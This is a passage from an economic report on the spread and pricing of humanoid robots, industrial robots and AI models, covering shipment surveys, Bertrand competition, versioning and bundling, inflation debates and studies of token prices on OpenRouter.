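| Average selling price | 593,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan | −72% |
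| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan | 62,200 yuan | −15% |

Unitree's prices fell almost five times as much as its production costs in percentage terms. In 2023 it charged about eight times what a robot cost to make, and in 2025 less than three times. Early buyers were therefore paying mostly for research and for the lack of alternatives. With its fixed costs spread over many more robots, and with many more competitors, Unitree could charge less without making the robots much more cheaply. A learning curve fitted to its prices would greatly exaggerate how fast its costs were falling.

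Averages also fall when customers switch to smaller models. Unitree now sells its R1 from 26,900 yuan (about $4,000), well below its average production cost in 2025, and Noetix sells a small humanoid called Bumi for 9,998 yuan. The lowest-priced robots can't lift boxes all day, and Matrix Robotics charges around $99,000 for a robot nearly 1.7 metres tall with finely controlled hands.

Unitree's revenue rose 48.5 percent in the first half of 2026, to about 1.15 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). It shipped roughly as many humanoids in those six months as in all of 2025, so its unit sales grew much faster than its revenue, although the revenue figure also includes its four-legged robots. Worldwide, humanoids brought in about $740 million in the half-year, which is what Anthropic took in every six days in the second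 quarter.

### Who buys them

Most humanoid robots are not yet used for the jobs people expect them to do. According to IDC, 69 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier. About 7,700 went to all other uses.

In Counterpoint's finer breakdown, more than 60 percent of the robots went to entertainment, research and training-data production, and about 19 percent to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or working in unmanned pharmacies. Factories took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots.

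Smart Analytics Global reports almost the reverse, with over 70 percent in industrial and commercial uses, which would be more than 13,000 robots. The most likely explanation is that the surveys define "commercial" differently. Counterpoint notes that one of Agibot's product lines is popular with companies in China that rent out robots for performances. These robots earn money, so one survey could count them as commercial and another as entertainment. Their work replaces a dancer or a novelty act and has little to do with moving goods.

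Even the 4,000 in factories and warehouses include trials. Counterpoint expected more of the pilot projects in industry and services to grow into large deployments only in the second half of the year. Chan reports that state-owned companies placed many of China's humanoid orders in 2025, for power plants and data centres as well as entertainment, and state buyers may order robots to support an industry the government wants to build. In Beijing, a customer who tried a cleaning service with a robot helper found that the robot sorted shoes and folded clothes, but a human cleaner came too.

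Based on these figures, perhaps 4,000 to 8,000 of the humanoids shipped in the half-year went to paid work other than shows, research and data collection. A smaller number did that work without a person beside them.

### Five million industrial robots

Factories have used robots since 1961, when General Motors installed the first one. Most are arms fixed in place that weld, paint or move parts, and many repeat a programmed motion without AI. Their adoption shows how fast machines spread once people know they work.

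The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million robots were operating in factories in 2025, up 9 percent from the previous year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
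| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

Installations fell in several rich countries while China installed 59 percent of the world's total. Chinese electronics factories installed 96,400 robots and carmakers 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 percent a year. It expects AI to make robots more capable and easier to install but does not expect a boom.

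The federation calculates the 5 million by adding up yearly sales and assuming that each robot works for 12 years. The stock grew by only about 410,000 in a year with over 600,000 installations because the calculation drops the robots that factories bought around 2013. The total therefore leaves out robots still in use after 12 years and includes newer ones that sit idle.

### Could Chinese factories do it quickly?

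Chinese manufacturers have expanded production of new hardware very quickly before, which is a good reason to doubt that robots must spread slowly. China's carmakers sold about 17,600 "new energy vehicles", the official category for battery-powered cars and plug-in hybrids, in 2013. They sold 331,000 in 2015, 1.26 million in 2018 and almost 13 million in 2024. Smartphones grew from an already large base, with worldwide shipments rising from about 170 million in 2009 to a billion in 2013, many of them assembled in China.

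Humanoid makers shipped about 18,000 robots in 2025 by IDC's count, almost exactly the level of Chinese electric vehicle shipments in 2013. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast in April that shipments would reach 510,000 in 2030. By September, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, 42 times the 2025 figure. That growth would still be slower than Chinese electric vehicles achieved from the same starting point. A consultant told China Daily that humanoid makers can get more than half of a robot's main components, including motors and reducers (gears that turn a motor's speed into force), from companies that already supply electric cars.

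The forecast is not implausible as a matter of manufacturing. But electric cars had a ready market, because people already knew what to do with a car and the government paid part of the price. When it cut the subsidies in 2019, sales slipped to 1.21 million. Humanoid makers still have to find enough jobs that their robots can do, and several seem to have more capacity than orders. Matrix, for example, told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026 but had about 1,000 orders. UBTECH, by contrast, raised its 2026 target from between 2,000 and 3,000 robots to 5,000. Customers outside China may also find humanoids harder to buy. TechRepublic reports that new American rules generally keep new foreign-made models of advanced robots off the U.S. market, and nearly all humanoids come from Chinese makers.

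Fast growth in sales also takes years to change how much work machines do. After their 71-fold increase, new energy vehicles were still less than 5 percent of the vehicles sold in China in 2018, and a much smaller share of those on the road. If humanoid shipments roughly doubled every year to reach 750,000 in 2030, the world would then have about 1.5 million humanoids, fewer than one for every 2,000 workers. Fast sales growth does weaken any claim that robots will need half a century to spread, as some nineteenth-century machines did. A useful robot at the price of a small car might take ten or fifteen years to spread, still far longer than a chatbot.

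### Work that the counts miss

Shipments don't measure hours worked, since a robot that the buyer stops using after a month still counts as one. Two small robots also count as more than one large robot that does ten times their work. Waymo's figures are more useful because California publishes miles and rides, from which anyone can estimate hours of driving. No regulator collects data on how many hours humanoid robots work or how often a person has to step in.

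Counts of humanoids also leave out much of the physical work that AI and automation already do, because most useful robots don't look like people. At the Beijing conference where the committee announced its figure of 40,000 humanoids, the company Robot++ showed machines that climb steel walls on magnets. One of its engineers told Tao and Zhang that workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical storage tank, while the robots need four days and no scaffolding. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses, about forty times the number of humanoids in IDC's half-year count. Most of Amazon's robots are low wheeled machines that carry shelves, and neither the humanoid estimates nor the federation's 5 million include them.

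## Economic theory of prices when copies are cheap

Software reaches users faster than machines do, but that doesn't determine its price. A well-known economic model supports the common expectation that anything a computer can copy will end up free, but only under conditions that sellers do their best to avoid.

### Bertrand competition

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens when firms compete on price alone, which economists now call Bertrand competition. Suppose two companies sell the same product, each can make as many copies as it likes for 10 cents apiece, and every buyer knows both prices. If both charge $1, they share the market. If one cuts its price to 99 cents, it takes the whole market until the other goes to 98 cents, and the cuts continue until the price reaches 10 cents. The price stays there because a company that charged less would lose money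 on every sale, and one that charged more would sell nothing. Two sellers are therefore enough to push the price down to the cost of making a copy.

Buyers also have to see the products as identical. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* uses the example of two petrol stations, which have to be next to each other because some drivers would pay more at a closer one.

Something close to this happened to telephone directories on CD. In 1986 the American phone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of New York listings, according to *Pricing Information* (1998), a set of university lecture slides. Rivals then paid workers in China $3.50 a day to type in listings, sold their own discs for about $200, and undercut each other until the price fell to marginal cost. Copying the listings was legal because American copyright does not protect bare facts such as names and phone numbers.

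In *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism*, the writer Jeremy Rifkin (2014) extended the argument to most of the economy. He began with Napster, which from 1999 let people share music files without paying for them. He expected sensors and networks to cut marginal costs to near zero in much of the economy within two decades. Goods would become nearly free, people would share many of them through non-profit groups, and capitalism would survive in a smaller role. His examples included solar power, which costs little per unit once the panels are paid for, and hobbyists who make things from recycled plastic on 3-D printers.

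The Cato Institute's review *Clumsy Case Against Markets* objects that Rifkin exaggerates how common near-zero marginal costs are. This seems right for physical goods. A sensor can reduce waste in a bakery, but every loaf still needs flour. Rifkin's claim is harder to dismiss for music and news, since copies of those cost almost nothing.

### Paying for the first copy

Even where copies are nearly free, somebody has to pay for the original. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a program, each copy costs 10 cents to supply, and 10 million people want one. The average cost is:

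$100 million ÷ 10 million + $0.10 = $10.10

At a price of 10 cents, the company takes in $1 million, which exactly covers the cost of supplying the copies. It recovers none of the $100 million, no matter how many copies it sells. With 10 million buyers, it would have to charge each one $10.10 to break even.

Now suppose a rival can copy the program for $1 million. With the same 10 million buyers, the rival's average cost would be only 20 cents, so it could charge $5 and make a large profit. The original developer can't recover its $100 million by leaving the market, so it will match any price above 10 cents rather than lose its customers. If both keep cutting, the price falls to 10 cents, the developer loses $100 million and the copier loses $1 million.

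A copier who expects this may stay out of the market, and the developer can then charge what it likes. If the developer expects a copier to enter, it may never write the program. Several companies can keep selling at 10 cents only if the development was funded or done by someone else, such as a government, volunteers or a firm that profits in another way.

If a rival has to spend another $100 million developing its own program and the two companies split the buyers evenly, each has an average cost of $20.10.

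For these reasons *Pricing Information* concludes that markets with high first-copy costs can't be perfectly competitive, and predicts either one dominant firm or several with different products. *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods*, a theoretical study, finds that when products differ in quality, the leading seller behaves almost like a monopoly even if anyone can enter the market. Varian is less worried about monopoly in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a survey of the field, because firms compete hard to become the dominant one, and a leader can lose its position quickly in a market that grows by 40 percent a year. WordStar and WordPerfect once dominated word processing, and VisiCalc and Lotus once dominated spreadsheets.

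In AI, the companies on OpenRouter that sell the same published model come closest to Bertrand's two sellers. But competition among them would push the price towards the cost of computing (83 cents per million tokens in the earlier example), not towards zero.

### How sellers keep prices above marginal cost

The simplest way to avoid a price war is to sell something different. If everybody values one chatbot at $3 a month more than its rival, its maker can charge nearly $3 more without losing customers. The other company can charge only its marginal cost. If tastes differ, with programmers preferring one model and novelists another, both companies can charge more than marginal cost.

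In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found signs of both kinds of difference on OpenRouter. Some new models mostly attracted new users, while others took users from competing models, and many apps used several models at once. He concluded that providers may be able to keep some power over prices despite rapid technical progress. But an app that already uses several models can easily send more of its work to the cheapest, which limits what each provider can charge.

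Having a distinctive product doesn't protect a seller from a much cheaper substitute. A printed set of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $1,600. Microsoft bought the rights to a lesser encyclopaedia and sold it on CD as Encarta in the 1990s. Britannica's sales fell by 83 percent between 1990 and 1996, according to *Pricing Information*, and the price of its own CD fell from $200 to between $70 and $125, which was still far more than the cost of pressing a disc.

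**Versions at several prices.** A seller can also offer a better and a worse version at different prices and let buyers choose. Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of a company selling information that some customers need immediately.

| | Impatient customers | Patient customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 40 | 60 |
| Value of the immediate version | $100 | $50 |
| Value of the delayed version | $40 | $30 |

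If the company sells only the immediate version, its best price is $50, and all 100 customers pay a total of $5,000. It could also sell the delayed version for $30. An impatient customer would gain $10 by buying the delayed version ($40 − $30), so the immediate version must cost no more than $90 to be at least as good a deal. The company then earns 40 × $90 + 60 × $30 = $5,400, and releasing the same information late costs it nothing extra.

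Sellers sometimes pay to make a product worse. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, describes an IBM laser printer that was identical to the standard model except for a chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. He shows that selling several versions benefits society if it brings in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. In the table it brings in no one, because everyone would have bought the immediate version at $50. Selling two versions makes 60 people get their information late, with no benefit to society.

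Chatbot companies similarly offer free and paid versions. Free users usually get fewer messages or a weaker model, but in this case the worse version also costs less to supply.

**Bundles.** Suppose a publisher has 100 articles and each reader values each one at a random amount between zero and $1. If it sells them separately, the best price is 50 cents, and the average reader buys 50 articles for $25. But almost every reader values the whole set at close to $50, because the high and low values average out. The publisher can charge $45 for everything and sell to about 96 percent of readers, which brings in $43 per reader. Readers get more articles, but the average value they get beyond what they pay falls from $12.50 to about $5.

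Bakos and Brynjolfsson proved in *Bundling Information Goods* that a seller can capture nearly all the value of a large enough number of independent items by selling them as a bundle, provided that copies cost very little and the seller can prevent piracy. If buyers' values for each item are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, a very large bundle becomes less profitable than separate sales once each item costs more than about 41 percent of that maximum. If only 1 percent of people want any given item, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent. Most physical goods cost more than that, which is why shops don't sell them in very large bundles.

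A monthly AI subscription bundles many possible uses, but each use costs the company something. At the computing costs estimated earlier, a casual user would cost about $6 a year to serve and a heavy user of agents about $6,100. A single price for unlimited use would lose money on the heavy user, so AI companies have good reason to limit usage or charge by the token.

**Lock-in.** If switching to a rival would cost a customer $40 in time and trouble, the current supplier can charge up to $40 more than the rival before the customer leaves. Varian cites a study in which installing a large business software system cost eleven times as much as the software, mostly for consultants, retraining and new equipment. Because locked-in customers are profitable, companies compete to get them, as when a printer maker sells a cheap printer and expensive ink. Some customers, such as people who rarely print,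 gain from this, but prices over a product's whole life are typically higher.

Lock-in looks weak among developers on OpenRouter, who can change models easily. But OpenRouter is a marketplace built for comparing suppliers, so its users may be the customers least likely to be locked in. A hospital that has trained its staff on one AI system and connected its records to it would find it much harder to switch.

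**Copyright and secrecy.** Napster showed how hard it is to enforce copyright when anyone can make a copy. AI companies can instead keep a model's weights secret on their own servers, because chatbot users need only the answers, whereas listeners need a copy of the song. Secrecy protects the model better than copyright protects music, though a rival can still train a cheaper model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

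### Why some goods are free anyway

Some companies charge users nothing because someone else, such as an advertiser, pays. In 1998 the search engine Infoseek charged advertisers 1.3 cents per view of an ordinary advertisement and 5 cents per view of one linked to the user's search terms. At 1.3 cents, one view would pay for about 30 short chatbot answers, which cost 0.04 cents each, as calculated earlier. Long tasks for AI agents cost far more, so advertising is less likely to cover them.

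A company may also give a product away to sell something else. Yahoo used to offer stock prices free with a twenty-minute delay and charge $9.95 a month for live prices. Sun, a computer maker, offered its StarOffice programs for free because Microsoft Office was so dominant that a modest discount would have had little effect.

A company can also fund a service through the data it collects from customers. AmeriServe, which supplied paper goods to fast-food restaurants, found that its order records let it forecast the restaurants' needs better than they could. It could then charge for the forecasts or add their value to the price of its paper goods. A chatbot company can similarly use conversations to improve its models.

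Rifkin knew that companies give away a basic product to sell a better one, but he argued that too few people will pay for extras. One in twelve ChatGPT users pays, which could support either side, since that is a small share but comes to 100 million people. In all these cases the user pays nothing while the company still tries to make money, so a price of zero is not evidence that a good has left the market.

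### When all the servers are busy

Bertrand's model assumes that sellers can always make another copy. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth criticised the model, pointing out that a seller with limited capacity has no reason to cut its price once it has sold everything it can make. Capacity limits don't affect music files, but they do affect AI services, because every answer takes up time on a chip.

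Suppose all the servers together can produce 100 billion tokens an hour, and electricity costs 3 cents per million tokens.

| Buyers | Tokens wanted per hour | Most they will pay per million |
|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 60 billion | $5.00 |
| Office workers | 40 billion | $2.00 |
| Bulk translators | 50 billion | $0.50 |

If the price equaled the running cost of 3 cents, buyers would want 150 billion tokens, but the servers can produce only 100 billion. The price can rise to $2 before any servers sit idle, and competition won't bring it down, because a company already running at full capacity gains nothing by cutting its price. The running cost doesn't affect the price while the servers are full. If capacity doubled to 200 billion tokens overnight, some servers would sit idle, and Bertrand competition could push the price down towards 3 cents.

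Neither price would last. In the earlier example, a chip running at full load covered its hourly cost at a price of 83 cents per million tokens. Companies have a strong reason to build more servers at $2 and would build none at 3 cents, so over several years the price should settle near 83 cents, or lower if chips or models become more efficient. The translators would have to wait until the price fell to 50 cents.

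During a shortage, AI companies often keep the listed price the same and ration customers with usage limits or slower service, so the shortage can last for months without a price change. Robotaxis can also run short on a rainy evening, when the fare depends on how badly people want a ride. Adding cars takes longer than lowering the fare again.

### Price elasticity and total spending

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Write ε for the elasticity, p for the price and A for a constant that reflects the size of the market. If ε is the same at every price, then:

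quantity = A × p^(−ε)

spending = price × quantity = A × p^(1−ε)

When ε is less than one, people buy more as the price falls, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so spending falls. When ε is more than one, spending rises. The table shows what happens when the price falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
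| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

With an elasticity of 1.5, an AI industry could cut its prices by 90 percent and still more than triple its revenue. It would sell about 32 times as many tokens, which would require many more servers unless the price fell because each token took less computing. Economists have only begun to measure the elasticity for AI, and it probably differs between uses. Someone asking a chatbot for recipes won't ask ten times as many questions because answers become cheaper, but a company might have an agent check every document it owns instead of a sample. Elasticity can also decline once people have found most of the worthwhile uses.

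The elasticity that matters to one seller is usually higher than the one for the whole market, because its customers can go to a rival. A seller that sets its own price earns the most at:

price = marginal cost × e ÷ (e − 1)

Here e is the elasticity of demand for that seller's product, which must be greater than one. The most profitable price is twice marginal cost when e is 2 and 1.25 times marginal cost when e is 5. For Bertrand's identical products, e is infinite, so price equals marginal cost.

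### Cheaper software and the general price level

Software can get much cheaper without the cost of living falling. Even if digital services, at 5 percent of household spending, became free over ten years, that would lower inflation by only about half a percentage point a year. Households could spend the savings on other things, such as meals out and home repairs. Prices for these could then rise, especially where workers can't produce much more per hour.

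General deflation, a fall in the average of all prices, depends much more on central banks than a fall in the price of one product does. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2 percent. If cheap software pulled inflation down to 1.5 percent, the Fed could lower interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending, which would make other prices rise faster. This is harder when rates are already close to zero.

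There is more dispute about how AI affects inflation before the central bank has finished responding. The argument for lower inflation is that AI helps companies produce more with the same workers, which reduces costs and increases supply. Kevin Warsh made this case before he became chair of the Fed in May 2026. He argued that AI justified lower interest rates, while Michael Barr, a Fed governor, doubted that higher efficiency would lower prices soon (GlobeSt, *Debate Over AI Growth Pits Fed Exec Against Trump's Pick for Chair*, 2026).

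For prices to fall, companies also have to pass their savings on. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) presents a model in which better and cheaper AI reduces the costs of the firms that use it but increases their average markup, the gap between price and marginal cost. Customers therefore receive only part of the savings. If AI instead spreads because it becomes easier to install, smaller firms eventually adopt it and the average markup falls. In American data for 2019 to 2025, markups grew more in industries where the share of job adverts asking for AI skills grew more. This is a correlation across 86 industries, and it may arise because growing, profitable firms hire more AI specialists.

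The argument for higher inflation is mostly about timing. Companies have to pay for data centres before AI makes anyone more productive, and people who expect to be richer may start spending early. In simulations from *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, inflation rises immediately if households and firms anticipate the productivity gains. If nobody anticipates them, it falls at first and later rises moderately as incomes grow. In a separate model in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, good news about future productivity also raises inflation, by an amount that depends heavily on how the central bank responds.

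The effect on inflation and interest rates also depends on how long the productivity gains last. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, explains that a brief rise in productivity growth mainly cuts costs, so inflation tends to fall. If people expect faster growth to continue for years, households want to borrow against their future income and firms want to invest more. This raises the interest rate that would keep the economy in balance, and inflation will probably rise if the central bank does not raise its own rate to match. Jefferson (2026), the Fed's vice chair, makes the same point in *Economic outlook and supply-side (dis)inflation dynamics*. A lasting AI boom could therefore require higher interest rates than a short one.

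People who expect low inflation often cite the 1990s, when computers raised productivity while American core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from about 3 percent towards 2. Musalem points out that the Fed kept its main interest rate above 5 percent during that period, and that cheap commodities and growing world trade also helped lower inflation. In the 1970s the Fed overestimated productivity growth, and high inflation took hold.

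So far the effects on demand are easier to see. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, saw signs that AI investment was raising prices for chips, electricity, water, construction labour and software, even though software costs almost nothing to copy. By October, Warsh was saying that AI was affecting demand before supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports that in a November speech Warsh again stressed faster growth and did not mention inflation, though many of his colleagues blame data centres for faster price increases.

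American consumer prices were 3.7 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and that month the Fed raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. Much of the recent increase came from petrol, which the war with Iran had made more expensive, and tariffs had raised other prices. The inflation rate alone can't show how much AI has raised or lowered prices.

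## Price data for AI and other digital goods

Demirer and colleagues found that one measure of the price of AI fell about a thousandfold in two years, while another, the price buyers paid per token, was roughly the same at the end of 2025 as at the beginning. Both results are probably right.

### Holding quality constant

Demirer and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, which lists what each company charges per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and per million output tokens (the text the model writes). The prices go back to July 2023, with gaps until daily data begin in November 2024. Their token counts start in January 2025. They also have daily usage by firm from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent usage. Azure has more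 established customers but offers fewer models.

Because models change in quality as well as price, Demirer and colleagues held quality constant using a score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They grouped models by score and recorded the lowest price in each group over time. The score combines eight tests, including graduate-level science questions, programming problems and exercises in following instructions. About half of the models on OpenRouter had a score, and those models handled 87 percent of the tokens.

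GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens in March of that year, according to Du. Over two years, the price of the cheapest model with a similar score fell by a factor of about 1,000, equivalent to a drop from $30 to three cents. On average, the price halved about every ten weeks. Prices fell at least as fast for models at the level of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

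This method tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but few buyers may be using that model. Developers also know which tests matter, and a small model trained to do well on those tests may do worse than GPT-4 at other work. The thousandfold fall is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

### Why the average price stayed flat

In 2025 the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid, weighted by tokens, stayed close to $1 per million input tokens. For output tokens it moved between about $2 and $4 without a clear trend. The token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 30 to 44 on a scale of 100. As older levels of quality became cheap, buyers moved to better models.

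Suppose a seller offers two models each year, and buyers split their tokens evenly between them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Score 30, $3.00 | Score 50, $3.00 |
| Cheap model | Score 10, $0.30 | Score 30, $0.30 |
| Average price paid | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Average score | 20 | 40 |

A customer whose task needs only a score of 30 now pays 90 percent less. The average price the seller receives is still $1.65 per million tokens, as long as half of the tokens go to the best model.

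Whether the average eventually falls depends on how many tasks keep benefiting from better models. On OpenRouter, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher) in late 2025, but only 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Translation customers also used the lowest-scoring models of any category. Many of them seem to have found a good enough model, and they no longer pay extra for a better one.

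### Cheap models that most buyers pass over

Open-weight models should face the strongest pressure on price because many companies can run them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that they cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same score. Closed models still kept most of the market. According to the study's summary, the open share of tokens was consistently below 30 percent, but the study's weekly figures rise from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fall back to 25 percent in December. The drop came as developers adopted a closed model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was also cheap.

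Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025 and found an even wider gap in revenue.

| Open-weight models | Compared with closed models or the whole market |
|---|---|
| Average price, weighted by use | 16% of the closed price |
| Score on a test of graduate-level science | 90% of the closed score |
| Share of tokens | 21% |
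| Share of revenue | 4% |

They also found that open models were catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on the science test. A year later, it took 13 weeks.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores, and calculated what buyers would have saved by switching. Their main estimate for the whole market in 2025 is $24.8 billion, about 70 percent of what buyers spent. The estimate is rough because they scaled it up from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 percent of the market. Other ways of scaling up and matching models give between $20 billion and $48 billion.

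The calculation also leaves out the value of anything the tests don't measure. A company may prefer a closed model because it trusts the supplier, wants support, doesn't want to send data to a Chinese provider or would have to rewrite its software to switch. Nagle and Yue can't tell these reasons apart, and they don't claim that buyers are irrational. Whatever the reason, closed models' prices did not fall to match those of open models, which were a sixth as high.

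Companies that run the same open model charge different prices for it, although Bertrand's theory predicts a single price for identical products. Demirer and colleagues found large differences on the same day, with faster providers tending to charge more. Prices do change more often when companies compete to run the same model. Weighted by use, open models changed price in 10.5 percent of weeks, compared with 0.9 percent for closed ones. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale.

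### How much more people buy when the price falls

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing companies that run the same open model and measuring how each company's token sales changed when its price changed. A simple comparison across all models gives an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also sell more. Comparing only companies that run the same model gives 1.08, and adding controls for each company gives 1.11.

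At a price elasticity of 1.11, a price cut of 90 percent would multiply the quantity sold by about 13 and spending by about 1.3. But the margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so total spending could also fall. The estimate also includes customers who only switched providers, so market-wide demand should respond less to price.

The estimate covers only day-to-day changes and may miss slower ones. A seller facing an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize its profit by charging ten times its marginal cost. A provider with 20 competitors selling the same model seems unlikely to be able to do that, so customers probably switch more than the daily data show. Firms also take months to build new products around cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues think the large growth in token use over the years could reflect such long-run responses, which their method can't detect.

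### Separate trends for cheap and expensive models

Du compiled 62 prices by hand for 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers and fitted a curve of steady decline to each:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), with half-life = ln 2 ÷ λ

P is the price per million input tokens after t years, P₀ is the starting price, and the half-life is the time the price takes to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Variation explained by the curve |
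|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices for cheap models fell quickly, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. The release of reasoning models in 2024 pushed top prices up. In the third quarter of that year, reasoning models cost 83 times as much as other models. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released one at 55 cents, they cost only half as much as other models, but by the next quarter they were back up to 23 times as much. Du takes DeepSeek's price as proof that the premium came from market power, but that argument is convincing only if DeepSeek was covering its costs.

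Du defined the tiers by price, so a flagship model that drops below $5 becomes a middle model. The flagship tier therefore can't record large price falls. Du also applies the limits inconsistently, since the example of a middle-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30.

These half-lives are much longer than the ten weeks implied by Demirer and colleagues because Du tracks categories of model, whose quality improves over time. Holding quality constant, Du separately estimates that prices fell 99.3 percent, or about 140-fold, between early 2023 and late 2025. That is much less than a thousandfold, but either fall would make the best performance of 2023 very cheap by now.

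### List prices in late 2026

The next table lists standard prices per million tokens from the companies' own pages. The prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud are from November, and those from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* are from September. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from an earlier OpenAI page.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
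| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak hours | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 |

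OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same prices for their top, middle and bottom tiers, which suggests that they watch each other closely. The matching prices could mean either that competition has eliminated their profits or that they are following each other to avoid a price war. The output price in the top tier is 80 times the price in the bottom tier. Larger models take more chip time, but the extra cost probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

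The next table compares these prices with those of earlier models in the same product lines. Prices for Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5 come from an earlier Anthropic page, and launch prices for GPT-5.6 come from an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Each pair gives the input price, then the output price.

| Product line | Earlier model | Later model | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 4.5: $1 / $5 | 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% |
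| GPT Luna | 5.6 at launch: $1 / $6 | 6: $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
| Claude Opus | 4.1: $15 / $75 | 5.5: $4 / $20 | 73% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6 at launch: $5 / $30 | 6.2: $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $10 / $50 | 5.2: $8 / $40 | 20% |
| GPT Astra | 6: $10 / $50 | 6.2: $8 / $40 | 20% |

Prices fell most for the cheap lines and least for the most expensive ones, as Du also found. Someone who always buys OpenAI's best general model has not saved much. In the summer of 2026 that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 for input, and OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra above it at $10.

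### The Luna price cut

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent, to 20 cents for input and $1.20 for output. It cut the price of the mid-range model, Terra, by 20 percent and left Sol's price unchanged. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. It lists a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving the model and an improvement of more than 15 percent in how efficiently it generates tokens. If these gains are separate, together they reduce cost by about 30 percent. OpenAI says years of other improvements also contributed, but the notice doesn't account for the whole 80 percent.

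Competition is the other likely reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the cut came three weeks after launch, much sooner than usual, and cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices. OpenAI also said that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in one year, within the range of the academic estimates, although OpenAI chose the comparison.

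In the same notice, the president of Replit, a programming company, called Luna the closest thing yet to "intelligence too cheap to meter", though OpenAI still charges for it by usage.

### Prices that went up

Two weeks after the Luna cut, DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging more at busy times of day. It had charged 28 cents per million output tokens for V4-Flash and 87 cents for V4-Pro. From August 16, it charged $1.32 and $3.96 at peak hours and half as much at other times (Rai 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

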